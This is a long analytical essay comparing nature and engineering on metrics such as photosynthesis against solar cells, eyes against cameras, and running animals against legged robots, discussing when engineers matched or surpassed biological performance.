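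Although breeders have shaped the modern soybean, its ability to convert light into plant matter is still mostly a product of evolution. Breeders raised yields mainly by getting crops to cover the ground faster and put more of their energy into seed, and better photosynthesis contributed little. Conversion efficiency also depends on the atmosphere. When researchers raised the carbon dioxide around the same soybean variety from 380 to 550 parts per million, its efficiency rose by 19 per cent, a small change compared with the gaps between plants and solar cells.

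The measured efficiency of photosynthesis depends on the period of measurement. Blankenship, Tiede and Barber (2011), in *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement*, report that over a year, crops typically store no more than 1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches their field. During rapid growth, the figure rises to 3.5 per cent for C3 plants and 4.3 per cent for C4 plants. Microscopic algae reach about 3 per cent over a year and perhaps 5 to 7 per cent for short periods, but only in tanks that people build and supply with gas.

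Part of the shortfall comes from competition. In full sun, a leaf may have to get rid of up to 80 per cent of the energy it absorbs to avoid damage, while leaves further down are short of light. Blankenship and colleagues suggest that absorbing too much light may still benefit the plant, because it shades its rivals. A field of paler plants might store more energy, but a pale plant among dark ones could be at a disadvantage.

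### Solar cells since the 1880s

A solar cell contains a semiconductor, a material in which light can free electrons to flow as a current. The American inventor Charles Fritts made the first selenium cells in the 1880s. Histories usually put their efficiency at about 1 per cent, and selenium cells improved little over the next seventy years. In 1954 Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, produced a silicon cell. The website Live in the Future gives its efficiency as 6 per cent. By the standard chronology, the manufacturer Hoffman Electronics reached 10 per cent by 1959 and 14 per cent by 1960.

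The record efficiency for a silicon solar cell with a single light-absorbing layer is currently 28.29 per cent, according to Bellini's *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency* (2026). The Chinese manufacturer LONGi made the cell, and a German institute confirmed the result. According to Solarserver's *Photovoltaik* (2026), LONGi says this is 96.2 per cent of the theoretical limit, which implies a limit of about 29.4 per cent.

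Engineers can get past that limit by stacking two materials. In a tandem cell, a layer of perovskite (a family of crystals) absorbs the more energetic photons and wastes less of their energy than silicon would, and the silicon underneath absorbs much of the rest. LONGi's tandem cells improved from 33.9 per cent efficiency in November 2023 to 35.5 per cent in 2026, according to PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*. pv Europe puts the theoretical limit for tandem cells of this type at up to 43 per cent.

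These are laboratory cells, and whole panels are less efficient. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) lists certified records of 26.4 per cent for a silicon panel of 1.9 square metres and 29.4 per cent for a tandem panel of 1.7 square metres. The measuring method also makes a small difference. A large silicon cell reached 28.1 per cent with its edges masked, while the best result for an unmasked one was 27.8 per cent.

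### When engineers matched the leaf

If nature's score is 4.3 per cent, the best figure for land plants in rapid growth, the best silicon cell is 6.6 times as efficient and the best tandem cell 8.3 times. The performance gap is then 0.8 to 0.9 on the logarithmic scale. Engineers matched nature's score in 1954 and doubled it by about 1959.

Reaching half of nature's performance would have given almost no warning that a match was near. Selenium cells never reached half of nature's 4.3 per cent, and Bell's silicon cell exceeded the full figure. The Bell researchers must have made worse cells first, but at most a few years earlier. Someone extrapolating from selenium in 1950 would have expected solar cells to take generations to match nature.

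Progress was much slower after that jump. Silicon cells went from 6 to 14 per cent efficiency in six years, then took 66 more to double again, largely because they were approaching their theoretical limit. The jump happened because solar engineers changed the material, and there is no similar jump in the flight data.

The design of the silicon cell also drew little on photosynthesis. Bell's researchers worked from semiconductor physics, although chlorophyll and silicon both absorb photons above a threshold energy and lose the excess as heat. Engineers didn't need to understand photosynthesis to beat it, since silicon cells were already well ahead of plants by around 1960, when biologists established that plants use two light-absorbing systems in series.

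A tandem solar cell is more like a leaf, since both have two absorbers in series, but the tandem cell arranges them better. The leaf's two systems compete for the same wavelengths, which cuts its efficiency nearly in half compared with a pair tuned to different ones. Blankenship and colleagues propose fixing this by replacing one of the leaf's systems with one that absorbs light out to about 1,100 nanometres. They compare the result to a tandem solar cell, so in this case biologists would be borrowing from engineers.

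Solar power supplied less than 1 per cent of the world's electricity until the mid-2010s, some sixty years after Bell's cell, mainly because panels were expensive. Inefficiency may have delayed the economic impact of flight, but it can't explain solar power's delay, because the first silicon cells were already more efficient than plants.

### Counting stored energy

These comparisons favor the solar cell because they treat electricity and sugar as equivalent. Sugar keeps for months, but electricity must be used or stored immediately. The cell also benefits from being tested in bright light, while a crop's yearly efficiency includes winter.

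Blankenship and colleagues tried to remove both advantages. They imagined solar panels powering an electrolyser, a machine that splits water into oxygen and hydrogen, which can serve as fuel. Splitting water takes almost exactly as much energy per electron as making sugar from carbon dioxide and water (1.23 against 1.24 electronvolts), so hydrogen is a reasonable stand-in for sugar. They started with a typical commercial panel of the time, at 18 per cent. Averaged over a year, its efficiency falls to about 95 per cent of that, and a good electrolyser keeps about 80 per cent of the energy it receives:

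0.18 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 0.14

A mismatch between the voltage of the panels and the voltage the electrolyser needs could waste another 20 to 30 per cent of the energy, lowering the overall efficiency to 10 or 11 per cent. That is still at least ten times the efficiency of a crop over a year and more than three times that of algae, but only two or three times that of land plants in rapid growth.

With the 25.2 per cent panel that LONGi launched in 2026, the same calculation gives 19 per cent, or 13 to 15 per cent after mismatch losses. In the laboratory, a group at Stanford University used a three-layer cell under concentrated sunlight in 2016 to turn 30 per cent of the light's energy into hydrogen.

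The same calculation, applied to older solar cells, gives a date when engineers could have overtaken crops at storing sunlight as fuel. With a modern electrolyser, Bell's 1954 cell would have stored a little over 3 per cent of the sunlight's energy as hydrogen, more than a crop stores and roughly the same as algae. With a 1950s electrolyser, the figure would probably have been lower. A selenium cell would have stored about half a per cent, less than either crops or algae. Engineers could therefore have passed crops in 1954, although nobody was running solar hydrogen plants at the time.

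Hydrogen is not food, however, and Blankenship and colleagues grant that no solar device can turn carbon dioxide into complex molecules as selectively as a plant. The closest attempts use living organisms. Also in 2016, researchers at Harvard University fed hydrogen from an electrolyser to bacteria, which used it to turn carbon dioxide into biomass and liquid fuel. They calculated that with ordinary solar panels the whole system would store about 10 per cent of the energy in sunlight. That is more than any crop stores, but the system relies on evolved bacteria for the step that engineers find hardest.

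Measuring efficiency at an earlier stage, before the plant makes sugar, favours the leaf. A Macmillan biology textbook calculates that a leaf captures at most 24 per cent of the incoming energy at that stage, which it calls comparable to a high-performance solar cell. Zhu and colleagues calculate that 26 per cent remains at about the same point. Silicon cells reached 24 per cent in the 1990s and 26 per cent around 2016, so on this metric they caught up with leaves some forty to sixty years later. This comparison is harsh on engineers because it sets the measured efficiency of solar cells against a theoretical maximum for leaves.

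### A device that builds itself

Plants also make and maintain their own equipment, whereas solar panels are made in factories and do not repair their own cells. Light damages D1, a protein that photosynthesis depends on, and plants constantly replace it. Blankenship and colleagues estimate that growth and maintenance use 30 per cent or more of the energy a plant stores.

There are two ways to take this into account. The first is to subtract the energy used to make the panel from its output. By common estimates, a modern panel generates that much energy in a year or two and works for 25 years or more, so the deduction is less than a tenth of its lifetime output. Even deducting 30 per cent, as for the plant, would lower the best silicon panel's efficiency only from 26.4 to 18.5 per cent.

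The second is to require that the device do the work itself, growing from something like a seed with only air, water, soil and light. No solar panel can do this. Everything evolution produced had to meet this requirement, but whether it belongs in the comparison depends on what the comparison is for. It doesn't matter to a power company, which can buy panels from a factory, but anyone who wanted energy collectors to spread across a landscape unaided would still have to plant seeds.

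| What counts | Nature | Engineers | Ahead | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in full sun, against a crop's yearly yield | about 1% | 28.3% | Engineers | 1880s (about level) |
| Electricity in full sun, against a plant in rapid growth | 4.3% | 28.3% | Engineers | 1954 |
| Energy captured before making sugar | at most 24–26% | 28.3% | Engineers, narrowly | 1990s to 2016 |
| Fuel stored over a year | 1% (crops), 3% (algae) | 10–11% in 2011 | Engineers | 1954, on paper, for crops |
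| Fuel stored by a device that builds and repairs itself | about 1% | none exists | Nature | Not yet |

The crossing date ranges from the 1880s to some time after 2026 depending on the metric, even though the leaves and solar cells are the same in every row. Averaging the dates would be meaningless because each row measures something different. Anyone using solar cells to forecast another technology needs to choose a metric based on what that technology is supposed to do, before looking at the dates. Otherwise it is easy to choose whichever metric gives the date one already expected.

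## Detecting light with eyes and cameras

Engineers have built light sensors that outperform the eye on most metrics, but this took well over a century from the first photographs. Working out what is in the image is a separate problem, and machines became good at it only recently. Eyes evolved quickly and many times, so comparing them with cameras can help show whether a problem that was easy for evolution was also easy for engineers.

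### The faintest detectable light

The eye's rod cells, which handle dim light, can each respond to a single photon. It is harder to tell whether a person can notice one. In the 1940s the physiologist Selig Hecht and his colleagues found that people whose eyes had adapted to the dark could report flashes of about five to seven photons. But the number of photons from an ordinary light source varies, so nobody knew exactly how many were in a given flash.

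Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, avoided this problem by using a crystal that occasionally turns one photon into a pair. One went to a sensitive camera and the other towards a volunteer's eye. When the camera registered exactly one photon, the researchers could be nearly certain that only one had gone towards the eye. Three men in their twenties took part. After 35 to 40 minutes in the dark, each heard two tones about 0.8 seconds apart, only one of which could come with a photon. He had to say which, guessing if necessary, and rate his confidence on a three-point scale.

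Of 30,767 trials, 2,420 had a single photon. The volunteers chose the right tone in 51.6 per cent of these, about 39 more correct answers than expected from guessing. Guessing would do that well about once in 18 experiments. In the roughly 250 trials where they were most confident, they were right 60 per cent of the time, which guessing would match about once in a thousand experiments.

Tinsley and colleagues estimate that only about 6 per cent of the single-photon trials produced a signal in the retina, so even someone who noticed every signal and guessed the rest would be right 53 per cent of the time. Still, the result depends heavily on the confident answers, and no volunteer's score was statistically significant on its own. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* is more cautious. It cites work with a single-photon source as finding that people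 detect hardly any of the retina's single-photon responses, and it gives estimates of the human threshold ranging from a few activated pigment molecules to several tens.

Machines can detect single photons, since the experiment relied on a camera that does. Photomultiplier tubes, which date from the 1930s, could do it decades earlier.

Engineers overtook the eye sooner on faint sources that shine steadily, because film can accumulate light for much longer. The French astronomical institute IMCCE says the eye adds up photons over about a third of a second and sees nothing below 20 photons per second. Cosmic Reflections' *First Photograph of the Orion Nebula* (2020) gives a shorter period, about a tenth of a second. If film registers 1 per cent of the light and the eye 10 per cent, film would register about 1,000 to 4,000 times as many photons in an hour as the eye does in one such period at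 the same telescope. The true advantage is smaller, because film becomes less responsive during long exposures. In 1883, 44 years after the first practical photographic process, the English amateur astronomer Andrew Ainslie Common photographed stars in the Orion Nebula that were too faint for observers to see.

### The share of photons registered

A sensor's quantum efficiency is the share of incoming photons that it registers. Florida State University's *Microscopy Primer* puts the eye's peak at 10 per cent in dim light and 3 per cent in bright light, while *Cosmic Reflections* gives at least 15 per cent for an eye adapted to the dark. *Physics Today* describes how researchers can measure the eye's efficiency. They make electronic images of a subject from known numbers of photons, find the one that looks like what the eye sees at a given brightness, and work out from it what share of the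 photons the eye uses.

Film registers only about 1 per cent of the light that reaches it, yet it was astronomers' detector of choice from around 1900 to 1980, according to *ASTR 1230 (O'Connell) Lecture Notes*. AI Impacts lists detecting light and recording light as separate design problems. Film shows why they are separate, since it detected a smaller share of the light than the eye does but could record far more.

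The charge-coupled device (CCD), which Bell Laboratories invented in 1969, is a silicon chip that collects and counts the electrons that light sets free. Cosmic Reflections puts its quantum efficiency at 70 to 90 per cent or more. *Hail to the Victors (CCDs)* describes how competing electronic tubes replaced photographic plates in the 1970s and were then replaced by CCDs. Early chips were small, so film remained better for photographing large areas of sky.

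A CCD registers 90 per cent of photons and an eye 10 per cent, a ninefold difference and a performance gap of 0.95 on the logarithmic scale. Engineers cannot widen the gap much further, because no sensor can register more than 100 per cent. They made this gain by changing the material, as they did with solar cells. A forecaster in 1960 who looked only at film would not have foreseen it, although photomultiplier tubes already registered a larger share of photons than film did.

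### Resolution for a given aperture

Light spreads slightly when it passes through an opening, so even a perfect lens blurs the finest details. For an opening of diameter D and light of wavelength λ, the finest pattern of stripes that can get through, in cycles (pairs of light and dark stripes) per degree of view, is:

f = (π/180) × D/λ

Diffraction limits an eye with a 2.5 mm pupil to about 79 cycles per degree in green light. People with excellent sight can resolve perhaps 50 to 60, or around 70 per cent of the limit. Nilsson (2009), in *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour*, explains that eyes come so close to physical limits because their size and shape vary almost continuously within a population, so natural selection can tune them finely.

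A phone camera with a 4 mm opening could in theory resolve 127 cycles per degree, but typical pixels limit it to about 50. That is about as fine as human vision, though the camera makes worse use of its aperture. Good telescopes have come close to the theoretical limit for their aperture since the nineteenth century. The Hubble Space Telescope resolves detail about a thousand times finer than a person can, mainly because its mirror is 2.4 metres wide. For a given aperture, neither evolution nor engineering can do much better than the other.

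### Energy use

The eye is probably still more energy-efficient than cameras, though the figures are rough. A rod cell in the dark uses about 100 million molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, per second. Each molecule supplies around 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so the 120 million rods in a human retina need about a milliwatt. Other cells and the energy lost in making ATP might bring the total to several milliwatts. A phone's image sensor typically draws a hundred milliwatts or more when recording video. Some sensors run on a milliwatt or two, but they have fewer than 100,000 pixels. The retina also does some of the image processing, which a simple sensor needs another chip to do.

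| Metric | Human eye | Engineered sensors | Ahead | Engineers drew level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faintest brief flash | One to several tens of photons | One photon | Engineers | Mid-20th century |
| Faintest steady source | About 20 photons per second | Far fainter, with long exposures | Engineers | 1880s |
| Photons registered in an image | 3–15% | 70–90% | Engineers | 1970s |
| Resolution, as a share of the limit | About 70% | About 40% (phone) to nearly 100% (telescope) | About level | 19th century |
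| Power | Several milliwatts | 100 milliwatts or more | Nature | Not yet |

Scientific American's *Designing Cameras That Work Like Eyes* claims that human vision never has problems with exposure or motion blur, but it is more accurate to say that people rarely notice them. The visual system can handle brightness levels spanning about nine orders of magnitude, but it does so partly by adjusting its sensitivity over time, and the brain hides much of the blur.

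### How fast an eye could evolve

*A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve* (Nilsson and Pelger, 1994) calculates how long natural selection would need to turn a flat patch of light-sensitive tissue into an eye with a focused lens. The patch starts as a layer of light-sensitive cells between a transparent outer layer and a layer of dark pigment. It sinks into a cup, so that light from different directions falls on different cells. The opening then narrows, which makes the image sharper but dimmer. Finally, part of the transparent tissue becomes denser and forms a lens. Each change lets the animal see slightly finer detail.

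The model divides this into steps that each change one measurement, such as a length or a protein density, by 1 per cent. The whole path takes 1,829 steps. Compounded, they amount to a factor of 1.01¹⁸²⁹, or about 80 million, enough to stretch a millimetre to 80 kilometres. To convert steps into generations, Nilsson and Pelger used a standard formula for how far selection shifts the average of a trait in one generation:

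R = h² × i × V × m

Here m is the trait's current average, and V is how much individuals vary, as a fraction of that average. The selection intensity i measures how far the parents of the next generation differ from the population average, in standard deviations. The heritability h² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit. Nilsson and Pelger chose 0.01 for V, 0.01 for i and 0.5 for h². The trait then changes by only 0.00005 of its average, or 0.005 per cent, per generation. The number of generations n is the solution of:

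1.00005ⁿ = 1.01¹⁸²⁹

This gives n = 363,992 generations, or about 200 per step. At one generation a year, a lens eye could evolve in less than 400,000 years.

*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that this was a theoretical model, although people sometimes call it a simulation. No virtual animals competed, and the calculation assumes that selection always favours finer spatial detail. If selection favoured it in only one generation in ten and had no effect in the others, the estimate would be 3.6 million generations. That is still short compared with the 540 million years since animals with good eyes spread through the seas.

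The model's bigger omission is the nervous system. It starts with light-sensitive cells already in place and contains nothing that interprets the image, so the extra detail is useful only if the animal can already act on it. Nilsson (2022) emphasises in *The Evolution of Visual Roles* that eyes, brains and bodies have to evolve together. Even crude vision needs nerve circuits that compare signals from different directions. To recognise another animal, a brain must also separate it from the background, identify it and choose a response.

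Chitons, small molluscs with armoured shells, allow a rough check on the model's speed. In *A morphological basis for path-dependent evolution of visual systems*, Varney, Speiser and colleagues used DNA and fossils to date the origin of chiton eyes. In one group, networks of simple eyespots evolved within a seven-million-year period. With three-year generations, Nilsson and Pelger's figure comes to about 1.1 million years, though Varney and colleagues give 2 million. Both are within a factor of ten of the chiton estimate, but this supports the model only loosely because chiton eyespots have no focused lens. Varney and colleagues found only one published estimate for vertebrates, about 30 million years.

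### How often eyes evolved

According to *The new biology*, an influential 1977 study estimated that photoreceptors evolved independently 40 to 65 times. In the 1990s biologists found that very different animals use related genes to build eyes. For example, flies, mice and humans develop similar eye defects when their version of the gene *Pax-6* is faulty. Some biologists concluded that all eyes descend from one ancestral eye. Nilsson's 2009 paper disputes this, because the same genes act repeatedly as an embryo develops and may originally have done something other than build eyes. Lineages can also reuse old genes to build an eye in a new place.

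The count therefore depends on what one calls an eye. All animal eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which seem to have originated once in early animals. If an eye is any group of light-sensitive cells next to shading pigment, then eyes evolved at least nine times in jellyfish alone, according to *Comparative Analysis of Convergent Jellyfish Eyes Reveals Extensive Differences in Expression*. Varney and colleagues add at least four origins of visual systems in chitons. Eyes that can resolve even a crude image occur in about a third of the major animal groups. Only vertebrates, arthropods (such as insects and spiders) and cephalopods (such as octopuses) make full use of object vision, the ability to pick out and identify things. Nilsson thinks that object vision may have evolved more than once within the arthropods.

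All four chiton visual systems grew out of small sense organs in the shell that already responded to light, so these origins are not independent trials from scratch. The number of slits for nerves at the edge of the shell plates influenced which kind evolved, with eyespots evolving in species with many slits and eyes with lenses in species with few. The repeated origins show that eyes evolve readily in animals that already have the parts, but they are much weaker evidence of how hard it was to evolve the parts. They are still better evidence than the single known origin of human-level intelligence, which people would observe however unlikely it was.

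### Evolving eyes in a computer

In *What if eye...?*, Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025) included the brain, which Nilsson and Pelger had left out. They evolved artificial animals whose "genes" set the number, position and optics of their eyes and the size of their neural network. In every generation, each animal learned its task from scratch by trial and error, and the best performers shaped the next generation.

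In all the populations, the first animals had a single eye with one light sensor. Animals that had to cross a maze quickly without hitting the walls ended up with seven eyes spread around the body, each with four sensors. Animals that had to tell food from similar-looking poison evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 sensors each.

In another experiment, only the pupil could change at first. It shrank almost to a pinhole, as the eye's opening does in Nilsson and Pelger's model, and performance levelled off because so little light got in. After 30 generations the researchers let the optics mutate too. Performance dipped, but the animals evolved focusing lenses after about generation 50 and could reliably find food by generation 130.

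Those 130 generations don't indicate how long real eyes took to evolve, because the search method was far more efficient than natural selection. The researchers also supplied a ready-made learning algorithm and let the shape and refractive index of a lens mutate. They rewarded success at each task but did not specify the finished eye. Lund University's *Researchers create AI animals that simulate the evolution of vision* says that the animals received no instructions, which is true only in that last sense. The simulation is better evidence about why lenses are useful than about how likely they are to appear.

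Tiwary and colleagues' most relevant result for engineers came from varying the sharpness of the eyes and the size of the network separately. A larger network improved performance only if the eyes became sharper too, and sharper eyes brought diminishing returns if the network stayed the same size. Telling objects apart required sharper eyes than finding a way through the maze.

### From sensing to understanding

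Cameras developed in a similar order. By the 1980s engineers had sensors several times as efficient as the eye, but no program could reliably name the objects in an ordinary photograph. In 1966 Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had proposed that students build a significant part of a visual system over one summer. Progress was slow until about 2012, when neural networks trained on more than a million labelled pictures far outperformed older methods. By 2015 the best programs made fewer errors than a trained human volunteer when sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, though this is a narrower skill than an animal's object vision.

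Light sensors came before object recognition in both evolution and engineering, and they evolved far more often. But the time engineers needed for each does not clearly support the idea that what evolution does often is easy for engineers. They took about 50 years to get from Papert's project to matching people on that test, and around 135 to get from the first practical photographs to an image sensor that clearly registered a larger share of photons than the eye. Recognition came later partly because nobody could seriously attempt it without computers.

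Colour is a clearer counterexample. *Molecular palaeontology illuminates the evolution of ecdysozoan vision* reports that colour vision is known to have arisen only twice, and that the arthropods' set of light-sensitive proteins took 35 to 71 million years to accumulate. Engineers reproduced colour only 22 years after the first practical photographs, although its evolutionary history suggests it should be one of the harder parts of seeing. In 1861 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell showed a colour image made from three black-and-white photographs, each taken through a different coloured filter. A photographer doesn't need the several pigments and signal-comparing nerves that an animal does, because the same kind of plate can record all three images and the viewer's brain does the comparison.

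## Running animals and legged robots

An eye or a camera is mostly one device, but a running animal needs an energy supply, a skeleton, muscles, senses and nerves that all work together within a fraction of a second. Engineers have matched or beaten most of these parts individually, but until very recently their robots ran much worse than animals.

### Comparing the parts

Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024), in *Why animals can outrun robots*, divided runners into five subsystems: power, frame, actuation (the muscles or motors that move the limbs), sensing and control. For each they chose a few metrics, mostly per kilogram to reduce the effect of size, and collected representative values. They left out anything that no autonomous runner uses, such as spider silk and nuclear reactors. The values below come from Burden's *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots* (2024). Torque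 is turning force, and strain is change in length divided by original length.

| Subsystem | Metric | Animals | Machines | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Stored energy (kWh/kg) | 6.7 | 2.7 (petrol), 0.2 (battery) | Animals |
| Power | Delivered power (kW/kg) | 1.2 | 0.2 (petrol), 10.9 (battery) | Machines |
| Power | Refuelling rate (kW/kg) | 0.8 | 28,500 (petrol), 0.2 (battery) | Machines |
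| Frame | Stiffness for its density (MPa·m³/kg) | 10 (bone) | 71 (carbon fibre) | Machines |
| Frame | Strength for its density (kPa·m³/kg) | 85 (bone) | 516 (carbon fibre) | Machines |
| Actuation | Peak torque (N·m/kg) | 6–133 | 14–164 | About level |
| Actuation | Power (W/kg) | 50–350 | 1,000–10,000 | Machines |
| Sensing | Smallest detectable strain | 10⁻⁵–10⁻³ | 10⁻¹¹–10⁻⁸ | Machines |
| Sensing | Number of strain and touch sensors | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Under 100 | Animals |
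| Control | Signal delay along a one-metre leg | 8 ms | 0.1 ms or less | Machines |
| Control | Number of neurons | 1 million–86 billion | 40,000–1 million | Animals |

Machines lead in seven of the eleven rows and animals in three. Some of these leads are smaller than they look.

The result for stored energy depends on which losses are counted. The figure for fat is the energy that reaches the muscles, but the figure for petrol is the engine's mechanical output. Burden and colleagues put the efficiency of muscle at about 30 per cent. Applying that to fat leaves 2.0 kWh/kg, slightly less than petrol, although a petrol-driven robot's hydraulics also waste some of its engine's output. Electric motors waste little, so fat still provides about ten times as much usable energy per kilogram as batteries. The article's figure is 50 times, which is more than even the uncorrected figures in the supplement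 support.

The machines' lead in motor power is also smaller than it first appears. The figure of 1,000 to 10,000 W/kg is for bare motors spinning fast, and a leg needs slower, stronger movements. Once engineers add gears and springs to provide these, the motors in the supplement deliver 94 to 426 W/kg. One of them, an ankle drive from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), combines 329 W/kg with a torque of 164 N·m/kg, which still exceeds the supplement's best figures for human muscle, 117 W/kg and 133 N·m/kg. *Characterization and Thermal Management of a DC Motor-Driven Resonant Actuator* (2020) found that the actuators of small robots had on average 340 per cent more power per kilogram than their biological counterparts, but a motor can hold its peak output only briefly before it overheats.

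The row on neurons is the weakest because it compares brains with specialised chips that imitate nerve cells, while most robots run on ordinary processors. In *Why can animals outrun robots?*, a commentary on the article, Burden (2024) says the comparison is probably unfair, though he thinks a fairer one would favour brains even more. He also doubts that running needs so many neurons. One parasitic wasp destroys most of its roughly 7,400 neurons as it matures, and with fewer than 400 left it can still fly and find hosts.

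### When better parts make a worse runner

Burden and colleagues compared running animals and robots as whole systems on range (how far a runner gets on its own), agility (speed, jumping and turning) and robustness (how well it copes with damage, heavy loads or rough ground). They concluded that animals led on all three. A rhinoceros beetle can carry 30 times its own weight, and many insects keep running after losing a leg, while robots run much worse with a damaged leg or a large load.

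Burden's team did not put a number on this overall gap. According to Burden, the existing metrics for agility and robustness were inadequate, and the team did not want to embarrass colleagues by ranking their robots. The evidence about whole runners is therefore much less precise than the evidence about their parts, although few roboticists in 2024 would have disputed that animals were ahead.

To consider whether animals outperform robots because they have better parts, Burden and colleagues imagined a cyborg that burns fat and has carbon-fibre bones, muscles, fast cables and an enormous artificial brain. They suspected that it would still be less agile and robust than an animal, even in a simulation where its frame never broke and its controller had complete information about its surroundings. By elimination, they attributed robots' shortcomings to the way the parts work together. But they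 did not run the simulation, so the argument depends on their judgement as roboticists. *Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?* agrees that robotic joints and links perform at least as well as human ones, but it calls robots' control functions extremely primitive, which puts more of the blame on control.

HAMR, an insect-sized robot described in Burden's supplement, is a better demonstration than the cyborg. It moves its legs with piezoelectric actuators, which are crystals that bend when the voltage changes. On their own, these actuators vibrate 1,600 times a second and deliver over 300 W/kg, at least six times as much as a cockroach's leg muscle. Attached to HAMR's legs, they vibrate only 75 times a second and deliver 38 W/kg, less than the cockroach's 50. The performance gap on the logarithmic scale falls from about 0.8 to −0.1. HAMR-Jr, a smaller robot whose legs vibrate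 faster, gets 160 W/kg, again more than the cockroach.

An animal or a robot can therefore have better parts than the other but perform worse as a whole. A laboratory test gives a part the conditions that suit it, but in a body those conditions depend on the other parts. A more powerful motor may need a heavier battery, which the legs then have to carry. Parts can also interact in ways that nobody would predict from separate tests, and there are too many combinations to try them all. Twenty design choices with ten options each give 10²⁰ possible robots. Burden and colleagues suggest building small groups of parts that work well together, such as a motor, a spring and a force sensor in one joint, and then assembling robots from these groups.

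A lead in one part can also add little to overall performance. A nerve signal takes about 8 milliseconds to travel the length of a person's leg, and the fastest cable in the supplement cuts that to about a thousandth of a millisecond. A pendulum as long as the leg takes two seconds to swing back and forth, so the time saved is only 0.4 per cent of a swing. Making the cable another thousand times faster would save almost nothing more.

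The same caution applies to computing speed. Artificial neurons on a chip can respond in less than a microsecond, over a thousand times faster than living ones, but this did not make robots better runners. Machines that compute as fast as the brain may likewise be less capable than it is. A machine may also do well despite an inferior part if its other parts can make up for it.

### Cost of transport

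Efficiency is the one aspect of running with a widely used metric. The cost of transport, c, is the energy a runner uses divided by its weight times the distance it covers:

c = E / (m × g × d)

A lower cost of transport is better. It is the inverse of the second metric for flight, apart from the constant g. A walking person has a cost of transport of about 0.2, equivalent to 0.5 kg·m/J, which is within the godwit's range of 0.35 to 0.6.

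Honda's Asimo, a humanoid robot from 2000, was much less efficient. In *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys* (2004), Collins, Ruina and colleagues used its weight, speed and battery capacity to estimate its cost of transport at 3.2. That is 16 times a person's, although Scientific American reported about ten times. Asimo's computer continuously controlled the angle of every joint to keep the robot steady. Its motors may have used much of its energy speeding up limbs and then slowing them down again.

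A passive-dynamic walker takes the opposite approach. It began as a toy with free-swinging legs that walks down a gentle slope without a motor. Gravity replaces the energy it loses, mainly when its feet hit the ground. In *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (2005), Collins, Ruina and colleagues presented three robots that walk on level ground by adding a little power to such a design. The one from Cornell University weighs 12.7 kg and used 11 watts at 0.44 metres per second:

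11 / (12.7 × 9.81 × 0.44) ≈ 0.2

The robot matched a person in energy used per unit of weight and distance, but in almost nothing else. The *Supporting Online Material for Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (2005) reports that it could only walk forward, succeeded in about 30 per cent of attempts when best tuned, and broke roughly one component per day of testing. On the same energy measure, the robots from Delft and MIT scored 5.3 and 10.5, both higher than Asimo. MIT News reported that they used much less energy than Asimo, which is true per metre, because they are far lighter, but not per unit of weight.

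Cost of transport also determines range. If a runner carries a share f of its mass as battery or fat, with energy e per kilogram, it can travel:

d = f × e / (g × c)

Ranger, a later Cornell robot, walked 65 km on one charge in 31 hours. Burden and colleagues report that its battery made up 23 per cent of its mass. Such batteries hold about 0.2 kWh/kg, so if Ranger used the whole charge, it needed about 0.26 joules per newton of its weight for each metre. They also say that it used half as much energy as a person by this measure, but in that case it would have finished with more than half its charge left. On either figure, Ranger walked very efficiently, but on a smooth track, where a small rock could have tripped it.

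If fat makes up 18 per cent of a person's mass, as the supplement assumes, the same formula gives a range of about 3,000 km, though nobody could burn all their fat and keep walking. People walk about as efficiently as Ranger but carry far more energy, so a single component, energy storage, does explain most of the gap in range. Burden acknowledges this and adds that the advantage disappears if the robot can recharge along the way.

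Robots that run and turn usually use more energy per unit of weight and distance than Ranger. MIT's four-legged Cheetah had a reported value of about 0.5 in the 2010s, between those of the Cornell walker and Asimo.

### Robots that outrun people

In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing and only six finished (Mukherjee, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, 2026). Most could hardly move without remote control, and operators guided them throughout, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). The winning robot took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds.

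A year later, more than 100 teams entered. Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026) reports that a robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. It steered itself, as did about 40 per cent of the entrants. Another Honor robot, controlled by a person, finished in 48:19, but the scoring favoured autonomous robots. The men's world record is 57:20. WAM's *Humanoid robot shatters human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) gives the winner's average speed as about 25 km/h.

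The robots still had help that no athlete gets. BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026) says that teams could pick up robots that had fallen. The winner, Lightning, needed this after a collision near the finish, and a robot from another manufacturer left on a stretcher. Finishing times also don't measure energy use. The four-legged robots in Burden's supplement have an average of 9 per cent of their mass in batteries. By the range formula, a robot with that share would need a cost of transport of about 0.3 or less to finish on one charge.

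At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, robots ran 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58 seconds, according to two state-run news outlets. Xinhua's *Humanoid robots beat men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reported heats of 9.39 and 9.32 seconds. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026) reported that the best time before the final was 8.86 seconds, by a robot called Tiangong Ultra, which also ran 400 metres in 38.15 seconds.

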